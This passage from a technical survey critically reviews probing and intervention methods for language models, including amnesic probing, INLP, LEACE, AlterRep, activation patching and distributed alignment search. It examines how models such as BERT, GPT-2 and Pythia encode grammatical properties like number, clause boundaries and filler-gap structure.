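The problem is worse for masked words, because a correct label gives BERT information about the hidden word that the context may not provide. In the original study, accuracy was 59.51% with fine part of speech restored, compared with 56.98% for unedited BERT. But restoring coarse part of speech gave 66.49%, even though fine labels carry at least as much information about a word as coarse ones. The result for fine labels therefore includes a loss of at least about 7 points, despite being higher than the result for unedited BERT. In the re-test, mean projection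 with restored fine labels reached 66.95%.

Even full recovery would not prove that the edit removed only the property. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained layer may use the labels to compensate for other information lost in the edit. It may also learn to extract information that survived the edit in a form the old layer could not use. This could explain how INLP's accuracy for dependency labels rose from 8.74% to 87.06% in the re-test, since a dependency label alone is rarely enough to identify a specific noun or verb. Retraining the layer on the edited vectors without the labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the labels.

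### Removing attention heads

Li and colleagues tried a variant that removes parts of the model instead of directions in its vectors. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. For each of five properties, they found the 96 heads that best allowed GPT-2 to label the property, removed them, and measured how well the model predicted text with the remaining 48. As a control, they kept 48 heads chosen at random.

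The average surprisal per token, in the same units as the training loss, was 3.42 for the intact model and 6.94 with random heads removed. Removing the heads for a property raised it to between 7.04 (semantic roles) and 7.64 (named entities). Most of the increase therefore came from losing two thirds of the heads, regardless of which ones. Any two sets of 96 heads out of 144 must share at least 48, which makes it hard to attribute the remaining differences to one property.

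Li and colleagues report that probe accuracy again did not match importance. Probes predicted part of speech most accurately, but it was only the third most important property. The other four properties, however, ranked in the same order on accuracy and importance.

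## Removing one property and measuring another

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's vectors to measure how much the model's word predictions depend on it. The same kind of removal can test how two properties are related. An experimenter removes property A, trains a new probe for property B, and compares its accuracy with the accuracy before the removal. The experimenter then removes B and tests A. A task that requires B, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, can replace the probe for B.

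### What each pattern of losses suggests

If removing either property makes the other harder to decode, the model may encode them in overlapping directions. But the same effect appears when the two properties tend to occur on the same words.

If only one of the two removals damages the other property, one property's subspace may contain the other's. For example, the 45 fine part-of-speech tags separate singular nouns from plural ones, so removing them also removes number from nouns, while removing number leaves nouns distinguishable from verbs. This asymmetry follows from how linguists defined the labels and is not evidence of which property the model computes first. A one-sided loss can also occur when INLP removes more directions for one property than for the other, such as 200 versus 20.

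If removing either property doesn't make the other harder to probe, a probe can read B from directions outside A's subspace. The two encodings may still overlap, since B may occupy more directions than a probe needs.

None of these patterns shows that the model computes B from A. Editing and probing the same layer only compares two encodings that already exist. For example, if the model has already used clause boundaries to find the subject, a probe may still recover the subject after the boundaries are removed. Editing an early layer and probing a later one comes closer to testing whether the model computes B from A, but the edit may have directly damaged an early encoding of B.

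### A subject probe that finds nouns

Correlated labels can produce a loss even when the model doesn't represent one of the properties. For example, a model's vectors might have a single grammatical coordinate, which is 1 for nouns and 0 for all other words. An experimenter collects 100 words that are subjects and 100 that are not. Nouns make up 90 of the subjects and 30 of the other words.

| | Nouns | Not nouns |
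|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 90 | 10 |
| Other words | 30 | 70 |

A probe for subjects will learn the rule "nouns are subjects", which is right for 160 of the 200 words, or 80%. Subjects have a mean value of 0.9 on the noun coordinate and non-subjects have a mean of 0.3, so mean projection removes "subject" by deleting that coordinate. Accuracy on subjects falls from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on nouns falls from 100% to 60%, the score for calling every word a noun. Removing "noun" deletes the same coordinate, so it has the same effects. Because removing either property lowers accuracy on both, the experimenter may conclude that the model encodes subjects and nouns together, although it has no representation of subjects.

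The random-direction control would not reveal the mistake, because removing random directions from a large space leaves the noun coordinate almost intact. The gold-label control might reveal it, because the restored subject labels would let the model guess which words are nouns with only 80% accuracy, making its recovery incomplete. Elazar and colleagues saw incomplete recovery for dependency labels and inferred that INLP had also removed some unrelated features. A more direct check is to train the subject probe on nouns alone. All 120 nouns have the same vector here, so the probe can do no better than call them all subjects.

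The outcome changes if the model also has a real subject coordinate, 1 for subjects and 0 for other words. The class means now differ by 0.6 on the noun coordinate and by 1 on the subject coordinate. Mean projection and LEACE both remove subject information, but they leave different values on the noun coordinate:

| Word | Before | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, subject | 1 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
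| Noun, not subject | 1 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Not a noun, subject | 0 | −0.44 | −0.3 |
| Not a noun, not subject | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

After either edit, a newly trained probe can still identify every noun. A later layer that learned to treat values above 0.5 as nouns would make no mistakes after LEACE, but after mean projection it would misclassify all 90 nouns that are subjects.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two linear edits delete the same subspace, a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors makes the same predictions after both. This holds when the training has a unique solution and doesn't penalise large weights. Choosing between LEACE and a complete mean projection therefore doesn't affect a cross-removal test that uses probes trained this way. The choice does matter when the rest of the model,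 which has not been retrained, processes the edited vectors.

### Why probes use features they don't need

In the noun example, the probe relied on nouns because no better feature was available. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, shows that a probe can use unrelated features even when the property's own features identify it perfectly.

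The proof concerns classifiers that find the widest gap between two classes, such as the support vector machines in INLP. In a simple example, four verbs each have a first coordinate that encodes number and a second that encodes tense. The plural verbs are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the singular verbs are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate separates plural from singular, and tense is unrelated to number across the four verbs. But in the two verbs nearest the boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two coordinates have the same sign.

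A classifier that used only the first coordinate would leave these two verbs at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ puts all four verbs at a distance of 1.41, so the classifier learns that direction, even though the first coordinate alone already gives 100% accuracy. Projecting this direction out moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, which erases the two verbs' difference in tense. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds of INLP cannot undo such damage and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the vector.

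Mean projection would avoid the problem here, because the plural and singular means, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), differ only in number. It would not help with the subjects and nouns, where the correlation shifts the means. The newer removal methods therefore fix only one of the two causes of unwanted damage.

To measure false alarms, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the property they would remove. One classified whether a sentence contradicts another, using vectors from RoBERTa. Its training examples either all contained negation words like *never* or all lacked them, so negation could not help it. Removing negation with INLP should therefore have had no effect, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60% when INLP removed the author's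 gender or race. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that all three classifiers used the removed property.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and sentences with number words tended to be longer. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points. The partial removal had made the classifier depend on length, which it had previously ignored.

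### Proposed remedies

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing every removal method on a classifier known not to use the property. They also propose a score for how far a classifier $f$ relies on a correlated feature:

$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\text{Acc}^*(S_{\min})} \right|$$

Here $S_{\min}$ contains the examples that break the correlation, and $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of a clean classifier, trained on data in which the correlated label never varies. In the noun example, $S_{\min}$ would be the 10 subjects that are not nouns and the 30 nouns that are not subjects. A classifier that labels nouns as subjects and all other words as non-subjects gets all 40 wrong, so its score is 1, the worst possible for a classifier that is no more accurate than the clean one.

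An experimenter can also balance the words before removing anything. If 60% of subjects and 60% of other words were nouns, the noun coordinate would have the same mean in both classes, and mean projection would leave it unchanged. Some pairs of properties can't be balanced this way because certain combinations hardly occur in the language.

SPLICE, a method from Holstege and colleagues, removes one property while keeping the covariance between the vectors and a second property unchanged. It requires the two properties to have separate directions, so it could not preserve the information about nouns in the first version of the example. It also can't test whether B remains after A is removed, since it preserves B by design. It could, however, preserve a third property that might otherwise confound the comparison.

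In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) identify a property's subspace from the language model's own probability distribution. Their framework accounts for correlated features. Under this framework, linear removal erased most of the information about verbal number.

### Six properties removed in turn

Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) ran the full cross-removal test on BERT-base in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*. They mainly wanted to know how each property contributes to the match between BERT's vectors and brain activity, so they used the text of a story that 18 people had listened to in a brain scanner. Removing any one of the six properties weakened the match.

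The properties describe whole sentences: length, depth of the syntactic tree, the sequence of top-level phrases (top constituents), tense of the main verb, number of the subject and number of the object. Oota and colleagues gave every word its sentence's label for each property except length. To reduce overlap between properties, they merged the labels for length, depth and top constituents into two or three classes each. They removed a property by fitting a regression that predicts each vector from its label and subtracting the prediction. INLP was about as effective at removing the properties.

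The table gives probe accuracy averaged over BERT's 12 layers. Several averages printed in the paper don't match its layer-by-layer figures, so the table uses averages recalculated from those figures.

| Property tested | Before | Length removed | Depth removed | Constituents removed | Tense removed | Subject number removed | Object number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.8 | 45.3 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
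| Tree depth | 76.8 | 76.5 | 41.8 | 76.8 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| Top constituents | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 46.3 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Tense | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 46.4 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Subject number | 94.6 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 51.7 | 70.7 |
| Object number | 94.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 50.2 |

For the first four properties, removing any other property changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. Tree depth and top constituents barely affected each other, although Oota and colleagues name them as exceptions. The clear exception is number, where removing either subject number or object number lowered accuracy on the other by 24 points.

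About a third of that loss is not specific to subject and object number. Removing any one of length, depth, constituents or tense also lowered accuracy on both by 7 or 8 points. Four unrelated properties are unlikely to share the same amount of information with number, so this part of the loss looks like a side effect of the removal procedure. The remaining 16 points could come from a shared encoding of number, but they could also come from correlated labels, since subject and object number were the only two properties whose labels were highly correlated in this story.

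The absolute accuracies should also be interpreted with caution. Always guessing the more common label would be right 83% of the time for subject number and 81% for object number, so an accuracy of 71% is below both baselines. Some of the drop may reflect a mismatch between the edited story and the separate collection of sentences used to train the probes.

Oota and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes anything correlated with the property and suggest that a larger dataset would help. It would if it contained enough unusual sentences to build a balanced sample, but more text of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the correlation.

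### A one-sided loss between syntax and meaning

In a newer study, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni found an asymmetry in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. To isolate a sentence's syntax, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To isolate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then projected one of these averages out of the sentence's vector.

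Acevedo and colleagues measured similarity by checking whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have counterparts that are close neighbours in the other. The score is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 when all nearest neighbours agree. Removing meaning had little effect on the similarity between sentences with the same syntax. Removing syntax clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, and removing the syntax of a random other sentence lowered it less. The researchers suggest that removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

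Their second measurement doesn't show this asymmetry.

| Edit | Accuracy on part-of-speech sequence | Correct paraphrase among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning removed | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax removed | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing syntax made it slightly easier to find a sentence's paraphrase, plausibly because a paraphrase usually has a different structure and the edit removes some of that difference. Each figure is also the best result from any layer, so there could be a loss in the middle layers that it doesn't show. The similarity tests joined the vectors of the last three tokens end to end when testing syntax but averaged them when testing meaning. The one-sided loss may therefore depend on how the experimenters measured similarity, and it is weak evidence that DeepSeek-V3 builds meaning from syntax.

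### Separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues asked whether BERT-base encodes grammatical number in the same way for nouns and verbs. They used Wikipedia sentences in which BERT had to choose the singular or plural form of a hidden verb, as in *The boy that holds the keys [goes/go] to the movies*.

Linear probes suggested that the model encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. In the first six layers, the direction for plural nouns was roughly opposite to the one for plural verbs, and in later layers the two were mostly perpendicular. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words may explain the opposite directions, since a form like *hit* can be a singular noun or a plural verb. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could still predict the number of both, so its success alone would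 not have revealed the difference.

They then trained INLP on one word class and applied the edit to the other. Removing the verbs' number directions from the subject noun did not hurt BERT's choice of verb. Removing the nouns' directions from the hidden verb's position had similarly little effect. But when they used the directions that matched the word class, accuracy fell by up to about 30 percentage points:

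| Layer edited | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun directions, at the subject | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb directions, at the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

In these layers, removing equally many random directions lowered the score by at most 1 point. The lack of an effect across word classes is more convincing than a typical null result, because the same edits had a large effect within the word class they targeted. It also answers the concern that INLP was damaging the vectors in general.

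The table also shows when information about number moves through the model. Editing the subject matters only up to layer 8, and editing the hidden verb matters only from layer 9, by which point BERT has copied the number to the verb's position. Editing the subject and probing the verb gives better evidence of a computation than removing one property and measuring another in the same vector. The hidden verb's starting vector contains nothing about its number, and the edit changes only the subject's vector. If a probe at the verb then loses accuracy, the edit must have disrupted the information coming from the subject, rather than directly deleting the verb's own encoding.

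Lasri and colleagues traced how the subject's number reaches the verb by blocking attention over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the subject, but by up to about 40 points when no word could attend to it, with the largest drop from blocking layers 2 to 8. Much of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence. Blocking any single layer had almost no effect, so BERT can transfer this information at more than one layer.

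In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for shared encodings across many more grammatical phenomena. They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights on 67 phenomena from BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units (single coordinates of the layers' output vectors) that best distinguished acceptable from unacceptable sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

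Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared 15% to 23% of their selected units, while agreement shared only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. But agreement units also shared 13% with units that responded to implausible word choices, so some of the overlap may reflect a general response to odd sentences. Two kinds of agreement could also share units without sharing directions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational, and they did not report a cross-removal experiment, which would disable the units for one kind of agreement and test another.

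### Changing the sentence instead of the vector

Any edit to a vector may also remove something unintended. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, avoided this by editing the sentence and letting the model compute new vectors. They used Spanish, where articles and adjectives agree with the noun. Changing the gender of the noun in *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("The talented programmer wrote the code") gives *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. A program followed the grammatical links from the noun and changed each word that had to agree. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled sentences to be correct.

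The program kept the rest of the sentence even when the result was unlikely, so *La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") became a sentence about a man giving birth. Such sentences separate grammatical gender from the contexts it normally appears in.

This gives two ways to estimate how gender changes a vector. The usual one subtracts the average vector of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns, which is the difference that mean projection removes. The alternative averages the differences between the two versions of each sentence:

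$$\delta_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h_i^{\text{masc}} - h_i^{\text{fem}}\big)$$

If masculine nouns in the corpus occur more often in sentences about football, the usual difference will include the effect of that topic. The paired difference will not, because both versions of a sentence have the same topic. In multilingual BERT, the paired estimates from two collections of text agreed closely, while the usual estimates varied more.

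Amini and colleagues then tested ordinary probes on multilingual BERT, a multilingual RoBERTa and a Spanish GPT-2. The probes predicted the noun's gender with over 90% accuracy from a vector meant to summarise the whole sentence. When the test set also included the altered sentences, accuracy fell to around 60%. Adding altered sentences to the training data raised accuracy but left a large gap. The original probes had evidently relied on contexts that tend to occur with one gender, so their accuracy overstated how well the vectors encode grammatical gender.

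A fall from 90% to 60% may exaggerate how much the probes depended on context, because the drop partly reflects a difference in baselines. About 81% of the gender-labelled nouns in the training and development data were masculine, so always guessing "masculine" would score well on similar sentences. The same guess scores 50% on the test set, which contains both versions of each sentence.

The paired differences also provide evidence on whether word classes share an encoding. For number, the difference for nouns had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the one for adjectives but only 0.59 with the one for determiners. The results for gender were similar. These figures come from multilingual BERT on Spanish text, so they don't contradict the separation between nouns and verbs in English BERT, but they suggest that some word classes share more of their encoding than others.

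Editing sentences is a limited way to test how properties relate. Changing a noun's gender also changes the articles and adjectives around it, so the noun's vector reflects all of those changes. Many properties also can't be changed alone. An edit can't turn a noun into a verb and leave the rest of a natural sentence intact, nor can it remove a word's part of speech altogether.

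## Changing a property, and whether constructions share one representation

Removing a property from a vector usually makes the model's predictions worse, and the rules of grammar rarely let us predict anything more specific. For example, if BERT loses the information that a verb is outside a relative clause, no rule of English determines whether it should choose *is* or *are*. Unrelated damage also makes predictions worse, so a removal experiment depends heavily on its controls.

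An experimenter can instead change the property's value. If BERT's vector for the main verb of *The skater the officers love is happy* is changed to place the verb inside the relative clause, the verb should agree with *officers*, so BERT should wrongly shift from *is* to *are*. If *officers* is replaced with *officer*, both nouns are singular and the same change should have no effect. In the original sentence, marking the verb more strongly as outside the clause should make *is* more probable. General damage to the vector is unlikely to produce all three results.

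### How AlterRep changes a value

Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method called AlterRep for their study of relative clauses. It starts with INLP, which supplies $m$ perpendicular directions $w_1, \ldots, w_m$ of length 1. Each classifier is meant to give words inside a relative clause a positive score and words outside it a negative one. A vector $h$ then splits into a remainder $h^N$, which scores zero on every direction, and a part inside the subspace:

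$$h = h^N + \sum_{i=1}^{m} (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i.$$

Amnesic probing keeps only $h^N$. AlterRep keeps $h^N$ too, but puts the scores back with the sign the experimenter wants. It flips a score that has the wrong sign, leaves the others as they are, and multiplies them all by a strength $\alpha$. The two edited versions are

$$h^{+} = h^N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad h^{-} = h^N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i,$$

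where $h^{+}$ marks the word as inside a relative clause and $h^{-}$ marks it as outside. At $\alpha = 1$, flipping a score moves the vector to its mirror image on the other side of the classifier's boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues used 8 directions and a strength of 4. They proved that all the original classifiers then give the intended answer, provided each boundary passes through the origin.

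Take the hidden verb in the skater sentence, and suppose for simplicity that there are two directions instead of eight. The scores are invented.

| Version of the hidden verb's vector | Score on $w_1$ | Score on $w_2$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0.5 | $h^N$ |
| Marked as inside, $h^{+}$ | 4 | 2 | $h^N$ |
| Marked as outside, $h^{-}$ | −4 | −2 | $h^N$ |

On $w_1$, the edit that marks the verb as inside moves the score by 5, while the edit that marks it as outside moves it by only 3. A main verb usually starts outside the boundary, so the edit that should cause errors is generally the larger one.

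### Running the skater sentence through BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues found the directions using the sentence templates from Prasad and colleagues' priming study. They generated 4,800 sentences for each of the five kinds of relative clause and the two kinds of coordination. The words *liked the book* are inside a relative clause in *My cousin that liked the book hated movies*, but not in the matching sentence *My cousin liked the book and hated movies*. Since *book* occurs with both labels, a classifier can't succeed by recognising the word.

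The test sentences had *is* or *are* as the main verb, with 1,750 sentences per construction. For *The skater the officers love is happy*, the experimenter hides *is* and runs BERT up to, say, layer 7. The experimenter then replaces the vector at the hidden position with $h^{+}$ and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The vectors for *skater*, *officers* and *love* are unchanged at that layer. The measure is the probability of error, computed from the two verb forms alone:

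$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\textit{are})}{P(\textit{are}) + P(\textit{is})}.$$

If BERT gives *is* a probability of 0.54 and *are* 0.06, the probability of error is 0.10. This probability should rise with $h^{+}$, because BERT should now treat the hidden verb as belonging with *officers*, and fall with $h^{-}$, because the vector marks the verb more strongly as belonging to the main clause.

### What happened in BERT

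Before any edit, BERT-base gave the right verb the higher probability 95% of the time when the noun in the clause was an attractor, and its average probability of error was 8%. The table shows the largest effect of each edit, averaged over the types of relative clause.

| Edit | Sentences | Change in probability of error | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as inside | All with an attractor | +14 points | 7 |
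| Marked as outside | All with an attractor | −2 points | 6 |
| Marked as outside | Those BERT originally got wrong | −16 points | 6 |

The 2-point fall was within the margin of error, but an 8% error rate left little room for improvement. The edit reversed BERT's preference in up to 30% of the sentences BERT had got wrong. This result needs some caution because selecting those sentences meant that BERT's probability of error on them was already above 50%, so any disturbance that made BERT less certain would also lower it.

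Editing random subspaces of the same size produced only very small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. Sentences where clause boundaries should not matter provide a more convincing control. The original edits had no significant effect when the two nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. BERT may withstand damage better in those sentences because agreement is easier there, but an edit that simply broke agreement would probably still have had some effect.

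The grammatical prediction is less general than Ravfogel and colleagues suggest. It is clear for object relatives, such as *the skater the officers love*, where the verb inside the clause agrees with *officers* and the main verb agrees with *skater*. In a subject relative, such as *the officers that love the skater*, both verbs agree with *officers*, so marking the main verb as inside the clause should not change its number. The same applies to passive relatives. Ravfogel and colleagues nevertheless predicted errors for all the types and averaged over them. If errors were as common after subject relatives as after object relatives, BERT would be linking the verb to whichever noun is in the clause, which is a cruder rule than the English one.

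Only edits to the middle layers, mainly 5 to 8, had the predicted effect, although a probe could detect clause membership with over 90% accuracy in every layer. This fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that editing grammatical number at a hidden verb has a real effect in BERT-base only from layer 9. BERT may use the clause boundary to determine which noun's number to bring to the verb, and no longer use the boundary after that. The two experiments used different sentences, so this remains a conjecture. The lack of an effect in other layers is also only weak evidence that BERT does not use their clause information, because later non-linear layers may use it in a form that AlterRep did not change.

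The result held in the middle layers of BERT-large (12 to 17 of 24) and in at least one layer of three smaller versions with four or eight layers, but not in a version with two layers. Random subspaces had larger effects in the small models. Varying the number of directions made little difference in BERT-base, but a strength of 8 began to cause errors in the control sentences too, perhaps because the vectors no longer resembled any that BERT normally produces.

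Ravfogel and colleagues then applied directions found with one type of relative clause to sentences with another type. The effects followed the same pattern but were smaller. BERT-base therefore seems to encode clause boundaries partly in a way that all the types share and partly in a way specific to each.

### Comparing BERT with the primed LSTMs

Prasad and colleagues had used the same templates to prime LSTMs by further training, so the two studies are easy to compare. In both, relative clauses of the same type were the most closely related. Adapting an LSTM to one type helped most with new sentences of that type, and the directions from one type affected BERT most when the test sentence contained the same type.

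They differ on what all relative clauses have in common. The trained LSTMs grouped relative clauses together no more strongly than untrained models did, so the word *and* in the coordinated sentences could explain the grouping. It doesn't explain the effect in BERT as easily. The word may have helped INLP separate the training examples, but it did not appear in the test sentences, and a direction that encoded only the presence of *and* should not affect the verb number BERT predicts.

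The studies also differ on whether the shared information matters for agreement. In the LSTMs, the similarity between object relatives and other relative clauses did not predict agreement accuracy. In BERT, changing the shared information changed the choice of verb. But the LSTMs were near chance at agreement across object relatives, so they may have had no working mechanism for agreement that either method could have detected.

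The disagreement between the priming and intervention results could come from the models or the methods, so it does not show that intervention detects something priming misses. BERT had trained on far more text than the LSTMs and could use the words on both sides of the hidden verb. The methods also differ, since priming by training compares whole sentences by the weights they depend on, while AlterRep changes one feature of one word's vector.

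Running both methods on one model would separate these explanations, but the experiment would have to be partly redesigned. GPT-2 has no hidden position to edit. It predicts the main verb from the vector at *love*, which is itself inside the clause, so the experimenter would need a different property, such as whether the next word is outside the clause.

### Activation patching

AlterRep constructs a new vector from the directions of a classifier. Activation patching takes a vector, or some other internal value, that the model computed for another sentence. The experimenter chooses two sentences that differ in one respect, such as these:

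- Source: *I know who the man liked*
- Base: *I know that the man liked*

After the source, the object of *liked* is already present as *who*, so the sentence can end with a full stop. After the base, *liked* still needs an object, such as *him*. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty object position the gap. The experimenter runs the model on the source and stores the output of one component, such as an attention head. The model then processes the base, with the stored output in place of the component's own. If $f(s)$ is the component's output for the source and $f(b)$ its output for the base, the intervention is simply

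$$f(b) \rightarrow f(s).$$

If the model now predicts a full stop instead of *him*, that component carries information about the filler. Repeating the procedure for every component maps where the information is at each word. Two constructions with similar maps may share a mechanism.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied an early version of this method to single neurons. While the model processed a sentence, they set one neuron to the value it would have had if the subject's number were changed, and measured the effect on the choice of verb form. In GPT-2, the layers with the largest effects depended on whether the subject and verb were adjacent. If they were, the effects grew steadily toward the top layers. If anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and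 again in the upper-middle layers, and disappeared by the last layer. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, also showed different patterns for the two cases, while XLNet, which was trained on words in many different orders, showed the same pattern for both.

In GPT-2, agreement inside a relative clause (*the friend the lawyers like*) looked like agreement in a simple sentence, and agreement across a relative clause looked like agreement across a prepositional phrase. How these models handle agreement apparently depends more on whether the subject and verb are adjacent than on whether the sentence has a relative clause.

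Finlayson and colleagues also compared the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of these neurons. This layer best matched their predictions, so the result probably overstates how well the model as a whole follows them.

### Learning which direction to patch

Patching a whole vector copies everything that differs between the two sentences. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to copy only the relevant part. The most common version in research on syntax learns one direction $a$ of length 1 and changes the base vector to

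$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\, a.$$

The edited vector has the source's score along $a$ and is otherwise the same as the base. For example, let $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, let the base vector be $(2, 1)$, which scores 2, and suppose that the source scores 4. The edit adds $2a$ to the base, giving $(3.2, 2.6)$. The part perpendicular to $a$ remains $(0.8, -0.6)$. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the general form, which rotates both vectors, swaps several coordinates and rotates back.

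INLP chooses a direction by training a classifier to detect the property, without regard to the model's predictions. DAS instead keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the direction $a$ by gradient descent until the edit makes the model predict the source's next word. If this succeeds, the direction is certain to affect the model's behaviour, at least on the training sentences, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the property.

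The usual measure of success is the change in log odds between the two continuations:

$$\text{ODDS} = \log \frac{P(y_b \mid \text{before})}{P(y_s \mid \text{before})} + \log \frac{P(y_s \mid \text{after})}{P(y_b \mid \text{after})},$$

where $y_b$ is the continuation that fits the base and $y_s$ the one that fits the source. Suppose *him* has a probability of 0.4 and the full stop 0.1 before the edit, and the edit exchanges the two values. The score is then $\log 4 + \log 4$, or about 2.8, which means that the odds changed by a factor of 16. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, treat scores of 3 to 6 as emerging to moderate effects and scores above 8 as strong ones.

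### Seven constructions with a gap

In many linguistic theories, questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share an abstract relation between a filler and a gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests this in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, using the following pairs.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
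|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after *know* | *I know who the man liked* (.) | *I know that the man liked* (him) |
| Embedded question after *wonder* | *I wonder who the man liked* (.) | *I wonder if the man liked* (him) |
| Main question | *Who did the man like* (?) | *Did the man like* (him) |
| Relative clause | *The boy who the man liked* (was) | *The boy and the man liked* (him) |
| Cleft | *It was the boy that the man liked* (.) | *It was clear that the man liked* (the boy) |
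| Pseudo-cleft | *Who the man liked* (was) | *That the man liked* (it) |
| Topicalization | *Actually, the boy the man liked* (.) | *Actually, the man liked* (the boy) |

The continuation after each sentence is in brackets. Each construction also had versions with an inanimate filler, such as *what*, and versions with an extra clause between the filler and the gap.

Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction on all the constructions except one, then tested it on the one they had left out. It worked significantly better on the held-out construction than on two controls, at every word position in the single-clause sentences. It should have failed if each construction had its own mechanism. One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other compared verbs that need an object, such as *liked*, with verbs that don't, such as *ran*. This second control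 had the same continuations as the embedded questions, so the direction did more than make a full stop likely.

The sharing was far from complete. Matching the filler's animacy mattered more than having trained on the construction. At the verb in the 1.4-billion model, matching animacy raised the score by about 4.3, while training on the construction raised it by only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. The usual grammatical account does not distinguish *who* from *what* in this way. Boguraev and colleagues compare the result to the lexical boost in priming. A less interesting possible explanation is that part of what DAS learned was to lower the probability of one particular pronoun, since the animate and inanimate sentences have different fillers and mostly different continuations, *him* and *it*.

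Directions from frequent constructions tended to work well on other constructions, and rare constructions tended to respond well to directions from others. Boguraev and colleagues infer that the model develops robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuses them for rare ones. The two clearest exceptions were the most and least common constructions. Directions from relative clauses, which had 504 examples in a corpus of 16,622 sentences, did not transfer widely. Topicalization, which had 6 examples, responded poorly to directions from other constructions. The researchers attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and had only seven constructions to compare.

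Transfer between sentences of different lengths was weak. Directions from single-clause sentences worked on the first few words of *I know who the nurse said that the man liked*, as expected, because a left-to-right model has not yet processed any sign of a second clause. The effect dropped at *said* and did not exceed the controls again until *liked*. With a fully general representation of a filler whose gap has not yet appeared, the effect should have persisted across the clause boundary.

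Desai and Nair repeated part of the experiment on a much smaller model, which had the architecture of GPT-2 small and was trained on about 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child hears and reads by age 12. Directions scored 10.56 when they moved between main questions and 9.79 between topicalized sentences. They scored 7.82 from topicalization to questions and 6.21 from questions to topicalization. Desai and Nair had expected questions to transfer better because they are more frequent, but topicalization did. Effects above 8 appeared only after about 50 million words, much more than children need. The score depends partly on the probabilities of full stops and question marks, so punctuation could affect the results, as Desai and Nair acknowledge.

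### The same attention heads

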